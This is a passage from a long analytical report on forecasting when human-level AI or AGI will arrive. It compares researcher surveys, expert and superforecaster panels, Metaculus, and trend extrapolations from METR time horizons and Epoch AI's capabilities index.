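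The forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. The curve for people who gave years reached a 50 percent chance of HLMI after 17 years, while the curve for people who gave probabilities took 34. In the raw answers, people asked for years gave a median of 20 years for a 50 percent chance of HLMI, while people asked for probabilities gave a median chance of only 30 percent within 20 years. One possible reason is that asking for a year assumes HLMI will happen eventually, while asking for a probability lets people answer zero.

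### Reading the median as a belief

The average curve reaches 50 percent in 2047, but that may not be the date a typical researcher believes in. An average can reach 50 percent without anyone thinking the chance is even. If one person is certain that HLMI will exist by 2040 and another is certain that it won't exist before 2200, their average is 50 percent from 2040 to 2200.

Adamczewski found that researchers' estimates of the chance of full automation by 2080 to 2100 formed two large clusters, one near 0 percent and the other near 100. Opinion on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was less polarised but still very broad. Among people who estimated the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70 percent of answers ran from 4 to 75 percent. The narrow band around the forecast in the survey's main chart doesn't show this spread, because it measures only how precisely the team estimated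 the average.

The framing effects are a more basic problem. If most researchers had a settled view of when HLMI would arrive, two random groups should have given similar dates however the team phrased the question. Most had probably never worked out a date, and only 7.6 percent said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would be developed.

Adamczewski recommends pooling the HLMI and full-automation answers and quoting a range. The pooled forecast gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Part of the difference from the published figures comes from using the median respondent's curve instead of the average one, a change Adamczewski had very little confidence in. The 2073 date is a compromise between two incompatible answers, so it isn't a better measure of what researchers believe, but pooling prevents people from choosing whichever date they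 prefer. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Changes between rounds are more reliable than the dates. The wording stayed almost the same, so any bias it causes should affect each round roughly equally. Both forecasts became much earlier between 2022 and 2023, which is good evidence that researchers' views changed, even if it's hard to say exactly what dates they expected.

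### Objections and replies

The response rate was 15 percent, so respondents could differ from non-respondents. Grace's team looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. The share of industry researchers among respondents was 61 percent of their share among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, but citation counts had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and people in Asia responded slightly less often, so correcting for that would make the forecast earlier.

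In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace adds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", which gave people with strong views about AI risk little special reason to respond. The 15 percent response rate is also higher than the roughly 10 percent that an analysis of other surveys would predict for such a long invitation list. These are reasonable replies, but the comparison with non-respondents covers only things that outsiders can look up, so it can't rule out that respondents and non-respondents with similar careers hold different opinions.

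The respondents' lack of forecasting experience is a harder objection to answer. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that subject experts often forecast badly. They reply that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate, and that governments have to rely on someone's guesses anyway. Averaging helps when individual errors point in different directions, but even a larger sample won't correct for question wording that pushes everyone the same way.

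The survey results mostly don't support some critics' suspicion that researchers place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever anyone asks, a pattern Armstrong and Sotala found in older predictions. Researchers put HLMI 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. A fixed habit would have kept the distance constant while the date moved later, but the date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. The 2023 result is more ambiguous because 24 years is close to 20, the sort of round number the habit would produce.

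Grace and colleagues offer one partial check on this. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is close to the direct forecast for HLMI, but the estimate still depends on respondents' guesses about how much remains, and progress in separate areas might not produce a machine that can do everything.

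### Newer surveys and the milestones already reached

The 2023 figures are now three years old. In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey about 50 percent larger, but AI Impacts notes that its response rate was only 4 percent. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on another survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Panels that are surveyed repeatedly, such as the one in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, track changes in opinion more closely.

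The surveys also asked when specific tasks would become feasible for AI, so some of the forecasts can now be checked against events. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year. In 2023, respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

In 2022 the surveyed researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as a sorting algorithm, around 2027, and a year later they expected it in 2025. 80,000 Hours judges that AI could arguably do this in 2023 and definitely could by 2024. The 2023 forecast was too late partly because the fitted curves start at zero on the survey date, so they can't place a milestone in the past even if every respondent thinks AI has already reached it.

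The 2023 respondents also gave AI at least an even chance, by 2028, of building a website that handles payments and of fine-tuning a language model without help. Coding agents can do both in 2026, so those forecasts were slightly too late.

The forecasts for mathematics were much worse. In 2023, respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, some time after 2047. This was later than their date for HLMI, which is inconsistent because HLMI must be able to solve such a problem. In the December 2024 round, which had more than 1,000 respondents, the median was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

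A related milestone requires AI to routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals, and to come up with those theorems itself. Solving problems that mathematicians have already posed meets only part of that requirement. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to reach the milestone shortly before HLMI.

The HLMI forecast isn't necessarily wrong by 28 years just because the mathematics forecast was. HLMI also requires machines to do every kind of physical work more cheaply than people, and success in mathematics is weak evidence about that. But the date of HLMI depends on whichever task takes longest to automate, and mathematics was one of the tasks the respondents had expected to take longest.

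## Expert panels, superforecasters and Metaculus

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys typically spent 16 minutes on the questionnaire, earned nothing for being accurate and never heard each other's arguments. Other projects question fewer people more thoroughly, or accept forecasts from anyone and score their accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruits both AI specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with an unusually good record of predicting events. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

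### Four months of argument

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people once the outcome is known, which doesn't work for events that may be decades away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described this problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, shortly before the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began. From June to October 2022, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters, forecast threats to humanity and the arrival of advanced AI. They worked through four stages, including discussion in teams, and could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

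For distant events, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. If those forecasters are careful and well informed, the best guess at their answer should be close to the best guess at the truth. However, the method can't penalise a mistake that all the forecasters share.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the XPT's AI results. For one question, forecasters predicted when a system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For another, they predicted when Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI existed.

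| Group | Median date of advanced AI | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 1% | 20.5% | 75% |
| All experts | 2046 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 2046 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only nine AI experts answered the first question and five answered the second, so their medians could easily have been different. The larger expert group also included specialists in fields such as nuclear weapons and biological risk.

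Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of discussion, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. The spread of dates for advanced AI shrank by 38 percent among superforecasters and grew by 35 percent among the AI experts, though with only nine experts, one or two changes of mind could account for that growth.

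Answers to a survey after the tournament suggest that the superforecasters' views were less settled than this agreement implies. They gave AGI, defined as AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, only a 13 percent chance by 2070. They also gave a 3.8 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, but a 3 percent chance by 2100. The probability for 2100 can't be lower than the one for 2070, because any such year before 2070 is also before 2100. The survey offered no rewards for accuracy, and people find such small probabilities hard to tell apart, but the respondents were chosen for their skill with probabilities.

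### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the same people answer five or six questions about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, or waves. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

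The institute looked for experts policymakers were likely to consult. About 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on its expanded recruitment list (7 percent) completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 28 percent of respondents but 14 percent of the original list. Employees of leading AI companies were underrepresented, at 8 percent instead of 18 percent. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences and found that the main results hardly changed. Weighting can correct only for recorded traits, and AI Impacts' check on non-respondents has the same limit.

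Many LEAP questions ask for three numbers. For the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, each person gives a low, a middle and a high figure, with a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance that the true value will be lower. The experts' median answers were 9, 18 and 28 percent. This format makes it possible to separate individual uncertainty from disagreement:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

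Across all questions in this format, the two parts were almost equal, so even a panel whose members agreed on their central estimates would have produced wide forecasts.

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers in the early survey waves. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the public expected less still. About a year after the experts answered, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert had given a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, and a quarter of the experts had put the chance below 30 percent.

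A first-wave question about overall progress is harder to interpret. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance. But an expert could answer 23 percent while being certain of moderate progress, if they expected 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid. Another could give the same answer because they saw a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid. The institute changed the wording of its report after readers pointed this out.

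Murphy and colleagues describe the slow scenario as a plateau near current abilities, but the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* argues that it already describes something close to AGI. If so, people who expected less progress had no scenario to choose.

### What the panel expected in 2026

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists answered questions directly about AGI. The definition required a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as human labour. Panelists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they expected this if it happened.

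According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both experts and superforecasters gave a median probability of 80 percent. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These years leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75 percent in 2065, which makes the overall chance 60 percent by then. Their unconditional median therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, though this is approximate because it relies on multiplying one median by another. Saying that experts see a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 makes their forecast sound earlier than it is.

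The panel also forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete with a given success rate. Task length here means the time a human expert needs to complete the task.

| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026, at 80% success | Year of an eight-hour horizon, at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

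The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result nearly matched the panel's year-end forecast, with more than seven months left in the year.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals have changed their minds. Wave 8 repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Superforecasters now expect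 nearly as much impact as experts do, and their median date for AGI is slightly earlier than the experts'. In the 2022 tournament, which used different questions and partly different people, their median was 14 years later.

### A pilot study of accelerating progress

The institute also worked with METR on a small study of whether AI could speed up its own development. In METR (2025), ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI forecasting or research estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

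This is a demanding threshold because growth in effective compute compounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have increased a millionfold in six years. Matching that increase in two years would require it to grow a thousandfold a year.

The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. The participants then answered again, assuming that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent and the experts' to 20.5 percent. Assuming success on day-long research tasks made little difference to either group, since many participants already expected AI to achieve that by 2027.

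The study thus found an observation that would remove most of the disagreement about acceleration, whereas the tournament's months of debate had left most of the disagreement about AI risk in place. But the two groups still disagreed about the consequences of acceleration. Experts gave a median of over 18 percent to each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while superforecasters gave each less than 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, but superforecasters were divided. The percentages are only suggestive, because the study had 18 participants and some may have understood effective compute differently.

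### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and the site combines the forecasts and tracks its users' accuracy. Its two main AGI questions date from 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, by the user Anthony (2020), sets the lower threshold, and *When will the first general AI system be devised*, by Barnett (2020), sets the higher one. Each requires one unified system that meets all of that question's criteria and can explain what it is doing.

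| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot competition | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Score 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Score 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad test of knowledge |
| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
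| Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the early history of the two medians.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | The Decoder |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
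| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Early 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Most of the change came in about a year, between early 2022 and 2023. Since then the forecast for general AI has moved later and then earlier again, and is now close to where it was at the start of 2025. The middle half of its latest distribution runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Metaculus's median for weakly general AI was 2026 in early 2025 and has stayed one or two years away.

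Criteria like these let everyone agree on whether an event has happened, but they also tend to make the threshold easier to meet. Question writers need tests that somebody can run and score, which favours short tasks with known answers. Tests of whether a system can work independently for months or have an original scientific idea are much harder to write. 80,000 Hours points out that a system could meet the criteria for general AI and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Developers can also train for a published test, in which case progress on it overstates general progress.

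A checkable criterion can also be too strict. The robotics requirement could push the date for general AI to long after software can do office work and research. The weakly general question was still open in the second half of 2026, when AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics. No AI company has much reason to limit a model to ten SAT papers or teach it an old Atari game. The Metaculus dates are therefore forecasts of particular lists of achievements, and AGI could come before or after either date.

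Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI. The latest median is 28 months, and the middle half of the distribution runs from about 8 to 117. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030. That is ten months before the median date for general AI, even though a superintelligence should be able to do what the general AI question requires, including building a model car. Medians of skewed distributions don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Even so, the mismatch is a reason not to combine Metaculus forecasts into a single timeline.

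In October 2022 the tournament's superforecasters forecast advanced AI in 2060, while Metaculus users forecast even the harder of their two milestones in 2040. Metaculus users choose their own questions, so the AGI forecasts probably come from people who are especially interested in AI. These people may be better informed, or they may have already been more inclined to expect AGI.

### Samotsvety and the pooling of forecasts

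Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong records, some of whom are also superforecasters. Its *Team achievements* lists first places in 2020 and 2021 on a forecasting platform now called INFER. In Samotsvety (2022), co-founder Eli Lifland said he gave Metaculus little weight on AI because its users have an incentive to make quick forecasts on many questions, and because he guessed that fewer than a fifth of those forecasting AI had done the equivalent of reading one long report on AI risk. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had at least read that report.

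Lifland pooled 11 forecasts by dropping the highest and the lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and for *n* forecasters:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

This method gives more weight than a plain average does to people who are nearly certain. If one person gives 50 percent and another gives 1 percent, the plain average is 25.5 percent. Their odds are 1 and 1/99, and the geometric mean of those odds is about 0.1, which is a probability of about 9 percent. Dropping the extremes first limits how far one very confident person can move the result.

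Samotsvety's pooled forecast in September 2022 was a 32 percent chance of AGI within 20 years. When eight members answered again in January 2023, their average was 31 percent by 2030 and 63 percent by 2050 (Samotsvety, 2023). The group attributed the change to thinking more about the arguments and spending more time using the latest AI systems. But the definition of AGI had also changed, from AI that transforms the economy to AI that passes a demanding Turing test, so part of the shift may come from a lower threshold.

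The pooling method made little difference to the combined forecast for 2030, because all eight individual forecasts fell between 20 and 40 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gave 30 percent, and Atkinson got 28 percent by fitting a curve to each person's answers before combining them. The headline median of 2041 is more sensitive to outliers, because it is the average of the eight individual medians. Six were 2039 or earlier, and the other two, 2050 and 2060, pulled the average later.

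Unlike Cotra's model, Samotsvety's forecasts also account for events outside AI research. The group thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20 percent more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan.

### From short questions to AGI

Samotsvety warns that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months, and superforecasters' records are similar. Some of their habits should help with any question, such as starting from how often similar things have happened and changing their minds in small steps. Others, such as leaning towards "no change", might not. Forecasters who lean that way often score well over a few months because the world usually stays much as it is, but the same habit could produce dates that are far too late when the forecast covers decades and the technology is improving quickly.

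The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Their record so far therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's AGI dates, even though the experts know more about the technology. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute expects questions that resolve in 2030 to show how far short-run accuracy predicts accuracy over five to eight years. Some of the forecasts discussed here have AGI arriving at about that time.

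### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have reached roughly the level of the best human forecasters on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems probably match superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. One system, built by Cassi, ranks above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment maintains the list of superforecasters, so it has a stake in the result, but its description of the comparison is correct.

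The ForecastBench results also come from short-term questions, so AI forecasts of AGI are as untested over long horizons as human ones. People did not foresee how soon AI systems would catch up with human forecasters. In LEAP's fifth wave, which the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench human benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). In October 2025, Metaculus users predicted that AI would start making better Metaculus forecasts than humans in January 2031.

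## Extrapolating measured trends: METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index

Besides collecting people's predictions about AI through surveys and panels, forecasters can measure what AI systems can do, plot the results against time and extend the line. METR and Epoch AI publish the two best-known measures of this kind. METR estimates the length of tasks AI can complete, mostly in programming, and Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of tests into one number.

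### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies 30-fold takes eight hours. The longest task takes 30 hours.

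METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human times. Each AI then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each AI's results:

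chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50 percent chance of success, so *h* is the AI's 50 percent time horizon.

Suppose an AI has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. A half-hour task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the AI's chance of success is σ(1.2), or 77 percent. Its chance on an eight-hour task is 23 percent. Its 80 percent horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. This ratio is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons.

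METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how long a human takes, and that AI usually finishes the same task several times faster. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

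A time horizon also depends on which people are timed. METR's professionals, like new hires, started each task with no knowledge of the project. On a small set of METR's own programming problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI results fitted the contractors' times better. Work that takes a newcomer two hours might therefore take an insider 7 to 24 minutes.

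### From two seconds to a working week

The 50 percent horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80 percent horizon doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues trusted the rate more than any single model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon without changing the rate.

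METR also noticed that models released since 2024 were improving faster than the long-run trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task set, which had 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Measured on this larger set, the time horizon of recent models doubled about every four months.

The new tasks soon became too easy for AI as well. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. So few tasks were still difficult for the model that METR could hardly measure the upper limit of its abilities. Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours,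 but by March thought this forecast was much too conservative.

In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its test tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. At an 80 percent success rate, the model's horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

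The human times in the new set are mostly estimates, because timing a single long task properly would require METR to pay several professionals for a week or more each. An error that affected every task by the same proportion would not change the doubling time, but if METR overestimates long tasks by a larger proportion than short ones, progress will look faster than it is.

### When the horizon reaches a month

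Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of 167 hours, one month of full-time work. They expected AI to reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The same calculation can start from Mythos Preview:

167 ÷ 16 ≈ 10.4, which is about 3.4 doublings

The wait equals the number of doublings times the doubling time. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon starts at 3.1 hours and has to double about 5.7 times.

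| Success rate | Horizon in spring 2026 | Wait at a 3.6-month doubling | Wait at a seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 12 months | 24 months |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 21 months | 40 months |

AI's 50 percent time horizon would reach one working month in spring 2027 on the recent trend and in spring 2028 on the older one. Both dates are earlier than the original range. At 80 percent success, the dates move to early 2028 and the second half of 2029. The choice of success rate therefore changes the forecast nearly as much as the choice of trend, and an employer might want a rate well above 80 percent. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99 percent because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

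The tasks cover only a few kinds of computer work, so none of these dates is a forecast of AGI. Forecasters who use time horizons to date larger milestones, as the AI Futures Project does, must also assume how long a horizon each milestone requires.

### Whether every doubling is equally hard

Two reanalyses published in autumn 2026 tested the statistics behind METR's trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR's method treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between two professionals would multiply or divide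 the horizons by 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which could also alter the doubling time.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans corresponds to the same increase in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty mostly rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes, but it hardly rose among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

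Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's graph. The new curve was more accurate than the old one at predicting results that weren't used to fit it. It changed the estimated horizons of several models from around the time of GPT-4 by more than METR's margins of error, but barely changed those of the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

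A doubling time from past data correctly predicts when AI will reach a month-long horizon only if difficulty keeps rising with task length at the same rate, and METR's 228 tasks don't test this beyond about 30 hours. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, perhaps because both require the same ability to keep a project organised, a small improvement would take the horizon from a week to a month. If longer projects bring new difficulties, such as mistakes that come to light only weeks later, the horizon could stall even while AI kept improving at the usual pace.

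Nguyen and Fithian also scored each AI on their difficulty scale without converting the score into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published trend. This is good evidence that AI's ability at such tasks has risen steadily, but weaker evidence about when AI will handle a month of work, because that date depends on how scores are converted into human time.

Horizons also vary with the kind of work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It describes the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark and notes that they depend on the people and problems chosen for the comparison. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

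### Work that needs judgement

A program can check the answers to METR's original tasks, which makes them easy to score but unlike much real work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. AI did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at about the same pace on both. However, a program could score even the messiest of these tasks.

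The November update added tasks that only people can judge. In one, AI had to design evaluations of AI for METR to use in its research. METR's staff scored the designs and found none good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, AI did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who doubts that AI will transform society quickly, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

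A plausible reason for the gap is that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. This is easy to do when a computer can check the answer within seconds, but much harder when nobody will know for a year whether a research direction was good.

AI is nevertheless getting better at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Forecasters can't extrapolate from these ratings as they do for software tasks, because METR has only a few tasks of this kind and the ratings don't measure how large the improvement was. This is a serious gap for takeoff forecasts, because AI would probably have to choose good experiments as well as run them to speed up AI research by a large factor.

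### One scale from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are informative for only a short time, because every model fails at first and the best models get nearly everything right within months or a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the short records from many benchmarks into one long record. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study.

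Their method gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope, α, is large when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both, because those models' scores show how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

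On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fitting doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily.

Epoch AI keeps an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic tracks its own models with an internal version of the index.

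A single number hides differences between models. Several Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The number also has no obvious meaning, so Ho and colleagues linked it to METR's results:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

For GPT-5 the formula gives a horizon of about three hours, reasonably close to the 2 hours and 17 minutes METR measured. A yearly increase of 0.55 in capability makes the horizon 7.6 times longer, so it doubles about every four months (the paper's main text gives five, but its formula gives four). This rate comes mostly from tests that METR doesn't use, but it isn't fully independent of METR's work because Ho and colleagues used METR's horizons to set the formula.

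Extending the trend to October 2028 gives a capability of about 4.4. Ho and colleagues convert this to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be 168-hour weeks, since the formula converts 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, roughly a year of one person's work. Nguyen and Fithian's objection applies even more strongly here, because the calculation extrapolates far beyond the tasks the formula is based on.

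### Algorithmic progress

The common scale also helps researchers measure algorithmic progress, which Cotra's 2020 model badly underestimated. They can estimate how much less computation a newer model needs to match the overall capability of an older one, whereas Hernandez and Brown compared models on a single image-recognition test.

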